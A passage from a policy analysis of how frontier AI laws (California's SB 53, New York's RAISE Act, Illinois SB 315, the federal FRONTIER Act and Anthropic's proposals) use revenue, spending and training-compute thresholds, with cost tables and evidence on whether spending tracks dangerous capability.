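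| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
| Models in use inside the company | No duty | Send the same office summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the safety plan |
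| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers; tell them their rights | Run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates |
| Fines | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The laws mostly divide these duties by how much work they take. A two-person team could write the basic report in an afternoon, and incident reporting takes almost no work until something goes wrong. A plan for managing catastrophic risk requires people who can test for dangerous abilities, and it commits the developer to carrying it out. Ability to comply is a sensible reason to limit that duty to large developers.

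The legislators mostly ignored revenue for duties that are cheap to meet and bear directly on danger. The state needs to know if a model escapes its developer's control and kills someone, whatever the developer's revenue. The whistleblower rules go further by protecting a frontier developer's safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 also has no ban on releasing dangerous models, so its dollar threshold cannot exempt developers from one, as SB 1047's did.

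The fines are harder to explain, because the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals a fatal incident breaks the law, but the act sets no fine for it. The Attorney General might be able to use California's general law on unfair competition, and employees can sue over retaliation, but both are weak substitutes. A smaller developer's limited means could justify a smaller fine, but not the lack of any fine for failing to send a report. The act already allows smaller fines, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The gap may be left over from the July version, in which only large developers had duties, so there was no need for the penalty section to cover smaller ones.

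### New York and Illinois

In March 2026, New York amended the RAISE Act to replace its cost test with California's combined test of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A lab with little revenue and one model that cost $150 million would have had every duty under the 2025 text, but it no longer counts as a large developer in New York.

Illinois copied the revenue figure too, but SB 315 requires developers above it to have yearly outside audits. A capacity threshold makes the most sense for this kind of duty, since developers must pay for audits whether or not their models are dangerous. Comparing the states also suggests that the figure is only loosely related to the cost of compliance. California's July amendments required audits at a threshold of $100 million in revenue, but later amendments removed the audits and raised the threshold to $500 million. Illinois restored the audit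 requirement without changing the $500 million figure.

### The objection that revenue says little about danger

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee in September that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build risky models, and quoted the warning from Bommasani and colleagues about developer-level thresholds. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the same period, argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it". The post also objects that the revenue test counts income from any business. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers.

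Some of the act's supporters invite this objection by treating revenue as a sign of risk. An article in Lawfare argues that the $500 million test places responsibility on the companies with the most powerful and potentially riskiest systems. Anthropic described smaller companies as "less likely to develop powerful models" in its letter supporting the bill. That is true of companies in general, but it can't justify this exemption, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A small company that hasn't done so would have no duties even without the exemption.

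The better reply is that revenue doesn't have to measure danger, because the FLOP test already does. Most of the act's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This answers the complaint about the 9,100 companies, since a hospital system with $2 billion in sales and no frontier model has no obligations under the act. The newsletter post itself predicts that nearly all such companies will license models from someone else.

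A reader of the post pointed out a possible problem with the act's count of operations, which includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. A hospital system that fine-tuned another company's frontier model might seem to have trained one itself, and with $2 billion in sales it would then be a large frontier developer. The better reading is that it would not be, because a frontier developer must be someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the hospital system used only a little. Still, the drafters could have made this clearer, and a mistake would be expensive for a big company from another industry because the revenue test would not exempt it.

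The DeepSeek example also shows a limit of the compute test rather than the revenue test. By public estimates, the models that made the company famous in early 2025 took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so SB 53 would not have covered them even without its revenue test. Covering capable models that are cheap to train would require a different test for models.

The reply fails for a developer that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million. Its model exceeds the FLOP threshold for concern, yet its revenue exempts it from the safety plan requirement. The trade groups' letter overstates the problem by describing the bill as covering only developers above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still produce a basic report and disclose accidents, but these duties do not replace a plan for preventing accidents. The exemption had little practical effect in July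 2025 because, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models above 10^26 operations, and both were rich. It will matter more as cheaper computing lets smaller companies train models above that threshold.

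## Federal proposals that count a developer's total AI spending

The states dropped training cost and chose revenue. Federal proposals use spending again, but count the developer's total. The fullest argument for this appeared in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed "entity-based regulation", in which frontier AI laws would apply to companies based on facts about the company, such as its research spending, rather than facts about a particular model.

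### The argument for looking at the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on general-purpose models that are meant to match or surpass ordinary human reasoning across many subjects. The text has no FLOP threshold. Because it includes planned spending, it would cover a fast-growing lab sooner than SB 53's revenue test, which uses last year's sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan offered the $1 billion figure only as an illustration and did not argue for it over, say, $300 million.

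Much of their case is that training compute is a weak sign of danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, even though its training compute stays the same. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

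Training compute is also getting harder to count. A lab may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run, or let a model keep learning after release. Legislators would have to decide whether each of these counts toward the total. If two states decided differently, the same model could qualify as a frontier model in only one of them.

The other argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A careless lab could let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. A lab might also own a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but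 a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky.

A spending threshold is meant to identify the companies where these dangers are concentrated. Only five to ten American firms were building frontier systems in 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of such companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise a spending threshold less often than a FLOP threshold.

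They also make the capacity argument that a high enough threshold spares startups. They add that it reduces the burden on regulators, since the government has few people who understand frontier AI and should not spread them over hundreds of companies. This second reason for a high threshold depends on the government's resources rather than the developer's.

The examples of stolen algorithms and sabotage are good reasons for duties that cover everything a company does, but weaker reasons for using spending to decide which companies have those duties, since a lab that spends $300 million a year can also have an algorithm stolen. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the two choices are separate. They write that a law could apply to any developer with one model above 10^26 operations and still regulate the whole company, which would bring many of the same benefits. A spending test would also prevent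 a big developer from avoiding the law by getting strong results from small models.

A small developer with a dangerous model does escape a spending threshold, and they take this objection seriously. They concede that entity-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. They would still want rules for the largest developers, whose systems would pose dangers of their own.

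They are less worried that developers would split their spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. Banking regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Members of Congress first proposed counting a developer's revenue rather than its AI spending. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which also covered workforce training and layoffs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a developer needed both more than $50 million in gross revenue and a model above 10^26 operations to count as a frontier developer. The definition of a large frontier developer was close to the one in the state laws. The draft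 would have required large developers to hire a licensed outside verifier and barred states from regulating model development for three years.

The $50 million floor would have exempted a pre-revenue lab from all of the draft's duties for frontier developers, including the duty to report a serious accident. No state law exempts pre-revenue labs in this way.

The two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as part of the same effort. They removed the revenue floor from the lowest tier and added spending tests to the higher ones. Congress had passed neither text by early December 2026.

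### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier have that tier's duties and those of any lower tier.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
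| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures in the past 36 months | Write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and pay fees |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such expenditures in the past 36 months | Hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its plan and safeguards are adequate |

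A developer reaches $1 billion in three years by spending an average of $333 million a year, a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text. It reaches $10 billion by spending an average of $3.3 billion a year. The $50 million revenue test comes to less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's figure. A lab with $100 million in yearly sales and $400 million in yearly AI spending would therefore count as large under the federal bill but have only the lighter duties in California.

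Developers would recalculate their totals on the first day of every month. Suppose a lab with enough revenue spends $100 million on AI in its first year, $300 million in its second and $75 million a month in its third. Its total reaches $1 billion at the end of August in the third year, so it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 September and normally has 90 days to publish its plan. If it later cuts back, the expensive months drop out of the total after three years and the heavier duties end, whereas under the first RAISE Act a developer's total could never fall.

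The bill counts more kinds of research than Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text because it covers all AI, not only general-purpose models. A carmaker that had trained one frontier model would have to add its research on self-driving cars. But the definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers. A lab that pays $2 billion for a data centre and uses half of it to serve customers would have to decide how much of the price counts as development. A lab just above the threshold would have a reason to attribute more of the price to serving customers. The bill contains no method for dividing such costs and does not specifically require the Commerce Department to write one.

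Including affiliates should prevent the expense-splitting that Ball and Ramakrishnan discussed. But the definition describes an affiliate as a company that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this includes a parent that owns a lab through a holding company but not one that owns the lab directly. This is almost certainly a drafting error, and a court might correct it, but Congress could do so with one word.

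The duties mostly become more expensive with each tier, which fits the capacity rationale. A large developer's auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own plan. A very large developer's licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the plan and safeguards make the models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks. The verifier must report at least every six months, and the developer must respond to any corrections it recommends. Nobody has to make that judgment for developers that spend less than $10 billion, though the Commerce Department would partly make up for this by setting minimum requirements for all large developers' plans.

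The bill is stricter than SB 53 on smaller developers in one respect. A frontier developer of any size could face fines of up to $1 million for each day it failed to publish a required report or disclose an incident, whereas California's act sets no fine for smaller developers. But part of the published report may be empty, because developers must describe the risk assessments they made under their safety plans, and an ordinary frontier developer has no duty to have a plan.

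### Emergency orders against any frontier developer

The bill's strongest power has no dollar test. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations would bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

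This avoids the mistake in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, whose dollar thresholds also limited their bans on dangerous releases. Switching off a small lab's only model might ruin the lab, but that loss is separate from the cost of compliance.

The Secretary still has to find out about the danger, and the information available depends on the developer's dollar tier. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk at a very large developer must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Large developers have yearly audits and send regular summaries of their internal risks. For an ordinary frontier developer, the Secretary would rely on incident reports, the partly empty public report and whatever members of the public send in. The government would most likely learn of a danger from one of these smaller developers only after something had gone wrong.

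The FLOP threshold also limits the Secretary's power to issue orders. A company that used 10^24 operations to distill a dangerous model, and had never trained anything larger, would not be a frontier developer, so the Secretary could not issue an order against it under the bill. An order against the original model extends to later models trained largely on its outputs, but it binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

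### A rule that can only raise the thresholds

SB 53 ties its dollar figure to "well-resourced" developers, while the FRONTIER Act, on paper, ties all its thresholds to risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the FLOP, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to set each one where it best includes the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leaves out the others. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats this standard.

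The sponsors described the bill differently when they introduced it. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for covering a handful of companies and "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". He said that tying coverage to research investment would spare smaller companies from red tape. This is the capacity rationale, and it describes only the upper two tiers, since a startup with a frontier model would be covered however little it invested. The press release also describes the framework as "risk-based", with requirements that depend on the developer's size.

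Heavier duties at higher spending could track risk if more spending reliably meant more danger, but the bill's updating rule doesn't distinguish greater from lesser danger. It gives the $1 billion and $10 billion thresholds the same target. If a developer that has spent $2 billion presents catastrophic risk, the $10 billion threshold is too high by the bill's own standard. If it doesn't, the $1 billion threshold is too low. The standard therefore cannot explain the two tiers, but the cost of compliance can, because a plan and a yearly audit are cheaper than continuous outside verification.

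The Under Secretary also may not lower any threshold, but must consider advances in algorithms and hardware and changes in the cost of training. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with 3 × 10^25 operations, a lower FLOP threshold would be justified under that standard, but the Under Secretary could not set one. The Under Secretary could still raise a dollar threshold to account for inflation. The Under Secretary must also consider how a change would affect the developers with duties, which allows some consideration of cost.

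If an agency can only raise the thresholds, developers below them can be sure that no official will bring them under the law. SB 1047 offered similar assurance with its $100 million threshold. Congress might have good reason to prefer this approach, since businesses have more to fear from an agency that can expand its own reach than from one that can only narrow it. But limiting the agency doesn't make the thresholds better at identifying dangerous developers.

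The FLOP threshold needs the most care, because the emergency power depends on it. Raising it to 10^27 would exempt a small lab with a 5 × 10^26 model from both the paperwork and emergency orders. A drafter who wanted only to cut the paperwork would need a separate threshold for the orders.

The bill's thresholds matter more because the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The ban would protect all AI developers, including those with no federal duties. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

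Suppose a retailer with $50 billion in sales has trained one frontier model and spends $250 million a year on AI. California now requires it to publish and follow a safety plan. Its AI spending over the federal bill's 36-month period would total $750 million, too little for the bill to require a plan. If the clause works as the sponsors intend, California could no longer require one either. The retailer could certainly afford the plan, though it may not be very dangerous.

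### Joining revenue and spending with "or"

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published the same day as Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, suggested covering developers with yearly revenue of around $100 million, or with yearly research or capital spending of around $1 billion. The company wanted to avoid burdening startups and "small developers with models at low risk". That phrase combines ability to comply with risk, but the thresholds can identify only small developers, not low-risk models, because a developer's size does not show how risky its model is.

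A year later Anthropic (2026) published a longer plan, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and has either over $500 million a year in revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or over $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. The revenue threshold was five times the 2025 figure, while the spending threshold was unchanged. The plan counts only revenue from AI, so it avoids the complaint that SB 53 counts income from any business.

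Anthropic says the thresholds are meant "to capture very large developers" and are based on what it currently knows about the training needed for potentially dangerous models. Again the company justifies the same figures by both size and risk. The plan separates these two reasons when it discusses change. It says that dangerous models may come to need fewer operations, and that a test of capabilities might then be better than one based on training. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and the plan doesn't limit it to raising them.

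The FRONTIER Act would place a developer in a higher tier only if it met both money tests, while Anthropic's plan would cover a developer that met either of its two. The plan would therefore cover a pre-revenue lab that spent $1.2 billion a year and a lab with $700 million in AI revenue that spent only $250 million a year on research. The FRONTIER Act would put both labs in its lowest tier, provided the pre-revenue lab had earned no more than $50 million in three years.

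Anthropic's plan is still not broader overall. The lab with $100 million in yearly sales and $400 million in yearly spending is large under the FRONTIER Act but meets neither of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's plan also has no lighter tier, so a developer below its thresholds would have no duties under it, not even to report incidents.

### The dispute over 10^25 operations

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. He asked whether that was still the frontier and wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive,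 Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that compliance costs would weigh most on small developers, which would help the big labs.

Sacks is right about the FLOP threshold taken alone. With the round numbers used earlier, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour and $7 million at $1. Many startups can raise that much. But Anthropic's June plan also includes dollar tests, which are meant to prevent the result Sacks describes. Under that plan, a startup with a $14 million model, $20 million in revenue and $50 million in research spending would have no duties, even if chips became cheaper.

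The objection therefore depends on whether the October draft kept those tests. A reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, suggests that it did. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as calling the draft a translation of the June plan's ideas into legislative language, though an incomplete one. If the draft did keep the tests, Sacks's word "eventually" has to be defended on other grounds. More companies will earn $500 million from AI as it becomes part of ordinary software, and the June plan leaves unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's large model has "developed" it. Both could widen coverage considerably, but mostly among established companies that can afford to comply.

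Cimino did answer critics of the draft's "risk thresholds", the amounts of harm that would let the government act against a model, though this could be mistaken for a reply to Sacks. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft required a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Cimino said that the figures came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The $1 billion damage threshold is easy to confuse with the $1 billion research spending threshold, which serves a different purpose in these texts.

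AI safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side, mainly over its duties and powers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc explains that evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue the order directly. Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

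## How well spending indicates dangerous capability

Anthropic bases its thresholds partly on how much training a potentially dangerous model needs, and the FRONTIER Act ties even its spending figures to catastrophic risk. Both positions assume that developers who spend more tend to build more dangerous models. That assumption combines the claims that money buys computing, computing produces capability, and capability creates danger.

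Spending can be a weak indicator of danger even when each link between them is strong. Suppose each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8 and the errors are unrelated. The correlation between spending and danger is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so differences in spending account for only about 26% of the differences in danger. The 0.8 is invented because nobody can measure danger well enough to calculate the real figure.

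### From dollars to computing

Four numbers determine the cost of a training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, give the formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It stays well below 100%, partly because chips have to wait for data. The factor of 3,600 converts operations per second into operations per hour.

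This example uses a run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the chip performs almost exactly the 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second assumed in the earlier examples. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price index of completed rentals from mid-October.

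1. One chip performs 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour.
2. The run needs 10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) = 70.2 million chip-hours.
3. At $2.74 an hour, it costs $192 million.

Other realistic prices and utilisation rates give very different totals:

| Price per chip-hour | 40% utilisation | 25% utilisation | 15% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contracts, October 2025) | $119 million | $191 million | $318 million |
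| $2.35 (one-year contracts, March 2026) | $165 million | $264 million | $440 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $192 million | $308 million | $513 million |
| $3.53 (advertised rates, October 2026) | $248 million | $397 million | $661 million |

The contract prices come from *The Great GPU Shortage*, a survey of buyers and sellers by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis. The lower utilisation rates fall within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections.

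Every total in the table is the cost of the same 10^26 operations, and the finished models could be identical. A developer that organises its chips badly pays more for the same computation.

Utilisation probably explains why estimates in the SB 53 debate fell on both sides of $100 million. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put a 10^26 run at $70 million, using a price of $1.80 per chip-hour that they called rather optimistic. Their total implies utilisation of about 72% of the peak speed used here, twice the top of Denain and Wu's range, though faster, less precise arithmetic could account for some of that. At the same price and 40% utilisation, the run would cost $126 million.

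Prices also don't fall as steadily as legislators tend to assume. Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the amount of computing a dollar buys had doubled about every two years. But according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the price of a one-year H100 contract fell from about $3.05 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose almost 40% in five months as demand exceeded supply. Suppose a law had no FLOP test and covered every model that cost more than $150 million to train. It would have covered a 10^26 FLOP run at 40% utilisation in early 2023 ($214 million), exempted the same run in October 2025 ($119 million) and covered it again in March 2026 ($165 million).

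The price of renting an H100 can change a lot within a month. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports figures from the trading platform Ornn that show the hourly rate rising from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September. The choice of index matters about as much. The first RAISE Act used average published rates, which sounds closer to October's index figure of $3.53 than to the other October figure of $2.74, and the difference comes to $56 million on a 10^26-operation training run.

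SB 1047's $100 million floor would have exempted training runs of 10^26 operations on H100s if the chips rented for less than $1.42 an hour each. Prices nearly fell that far in October 2025, when a quarter of one-year contracts cost about $1.45 an hour or less. A year later, as in 2024, the floor would have exempted no runs of that size unless newer chips did the work for less. Nvidia's B200 rented for about twice as much as the H100 in September 2026, so it was cheaper only for developers who could get more than twice the useful speed out of it.

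Total spending is an even looser guide to the size of any one model. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for the models they released:

| Company | Research computing in about a year | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
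| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, spent 50% more on research computing than its rival MiniMax but apparently less on final training runs. These shares are rough estimates, and MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one video model.

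Large differences in spending do indicate differences in computing. The totals in the price table vary by a factor of 5.5, so a run that costs ten times as much as another almost certainly used more operations, while one that costs twice as much may not have. Spending has also risen with computing over time. Heim and Koessler report that the largest runs used about four times as much computing every year. If each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, the cost of those runs nearly tripled annually. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also attributes the steep rise in training costs to the growth in computing. A $100 million threshold is now small for the biggest developers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $100 million a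 day, though not all of that was for training.

### From computing to capability

Heim and Koessler made the standard argument for using training compute to decide which models deserve attention. It starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's loss (its error in predicting data, such as the next word of a text) falls predictably as developers use more compute to train it. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if they fail or somebody misuses them.

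The practical advantages of counting operations matter as much to the argument. A developer can predict the number before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Cheating is also hard, because a developer that cuts the computing without improving its methods gets a worse model. On a particular benchmark, by contrast, a developer could deliberately do badly.

Heim and Koessler call the measure a "very crude proxy" for risk and propose using it only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would notify the government and test their models, and the test results would determine which safeguards the law required. Their general rule is that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and more provisional duties.

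Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in the 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She doubted that training compute was a usable proxy for risk at all and warned that fixed thresholds could soon be obsolete. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on the essay, suggests thresholds that change over time, additional measures and clearer rules for counting operations. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed existing rules, since those rules mostly use compute to trigger scrutiny. Both sides agree that compute is a poor proxy, and much of their disagreement is about how fast it will get worse. Heim and Koessler expected a gradual decline.

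The evidence since then has mostly supported Hooker. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later training usually added about 1% to the computing and rarely more than 14%. That advice now seems dated because of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built from it. The added training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original computing. With that training and more time to think, the score rose from 48% to 77% on a hard science test and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. If a base model cost $90 million, a similar upgrade would cost less than $9 million, keeping the total just under $100 million.

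The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a cleaner example because the comparison is within one training run. It scored 10% on a mathematics competition when its reasoning training began and 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much computing as training the base model. When Epoch AI wrote, computing for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, much faster than computing for main runs. A simple sum of operations counts both kinds of training equally, though reasoning training currently adds far more capability per operation.

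Distillation also weakens the link between spending and capability, because the student model benefits from computing that somebody else paid for. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If a developer could repeat that with a 10^26 model, the $192 million run would shrink to $5.8 million, barely above the $5 million floor for distilled models in the first RAISE Act. That might not be possible, since DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, and keeping 97% of its teacher's performance on the language tests of its day doesn't show that a distilled model would keep a frontier model's hardest skills.

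Developers do try distillation at scale. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. They estimate that all of MiniMax's final training runs for 2025 together cost about a third of the old $100 million threshold.

Even without a teacher to copy, developers need less computing every year to reach a given level of ability, because their methods and data improve. How much less is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three independent estimates, from before 2026, that all come out at about three or four times less each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. Starting from the $192 million run and keeping chip prices fixed, those rates imply the following costs for matching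 the same model:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $96 million | $48 million |
| 3 times | $64 million | $21 million |
| 10 times | $19 million | $1.9 million |
| 50 times | $3.8 million | $77,000 |

The fastest of these rates is hard to believe over two years, but even at the slowest, a model that matched the original would fall below both 10^26 operations and $100 million within a year.

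In December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a still higher estimate. It looked at the models that had reached each level of ability with the least computing yet, and found that the computing needed fell by 16 to 60 times a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Both developers were widely thought to have used enormous computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match theirs with much less.

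This is a good objection to using the number to measure scientific progress. It is less reassuring to a regulator, who needs to know how cheaply anyone can match an existing model, even if its developer wasted money training it. The commenter's two examples are also real cases of over-coverage if the threshold is meant to identify risk.

One finding supports the case for compute thresholds. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, had a larger advantage over an older design at larger scales. It cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements work like this, the biggest spenders gain the most from them and small developers catch up more slowly than the table suggests. But these experiments used a tiny fraction of the computing that frontier models use, and Epoch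 AI thinks better data explains much of the progress.

General capability is still strongly correlated with training compute, according to Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores. It is also strongly correlated with release date, which reflects the same effect as the table. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* predicts that new frontier capabilities will continue to appear where developers spend the most on computing. Heavy computing is therefore a good sign of who will reach a dangerous capability first, but a poor sign of who will have it two years later.

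The two failures also don't offset each other. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 and 165 above 10^25, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more models. It would also miss a growing number of small models with the same abilities. The growing number above the threshold doesn't by itself mean that the threshold covers too many, because if a model trained in 2025 could help somebody make a biological weapon, eighty models like it would be no safer.

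### Keeping the cost of running a model separate

The price of running a finished model, called inference, is separate from the cost of training it, though people sometimes quote falling inference prices as evidence that frontier training has become cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a model's output at a fixed level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Another study it cites found yearly falls by a factor of about 24 on one set of mathematics problems and only about 3 on another. These are the prices users pay for answers. A developer can spend $192 million training a model and then sell an answer for less than a cent, and a fall in the price of answers would not change the training cost that a threshold measures.

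The low cost of running a model also matters to the risk rationale because users can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out about o1. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computing during use could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. Suppose a developer trains a model for $50 million and a customer later spends $1 million running it on a single hard problem. The result may be as good as the ordinary answer of a model that cost $200 million to train, but the developer's training cost is still $50 million.

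According to the same paper, extra computing at the time of use stops helping at some point unless researchers find ways around the plateau. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computing might be unable to use most of it. A legislator could also count computing at the time of use, but then whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on what each customer did with it, and the developer could not know in advance whether the law applied.

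Models can also be cheap to run because they are small. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Someone who downloads such a model pays nothing for training and may spend no more in total than the price of a gaming computer.

### From capability to danger

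The last link has the least evidence. Heim and Koessler list several factors besides a model's ability that affect the risk, including whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people are both willing and able to misuse it, and how well society can cope with an attack or an accident. None of these depends on what the developer spent. If two developers each spend $192 million training identical models, the dollar figure is the same even if one lets anyone download its model and the other screens users and blocks dangerous requests.

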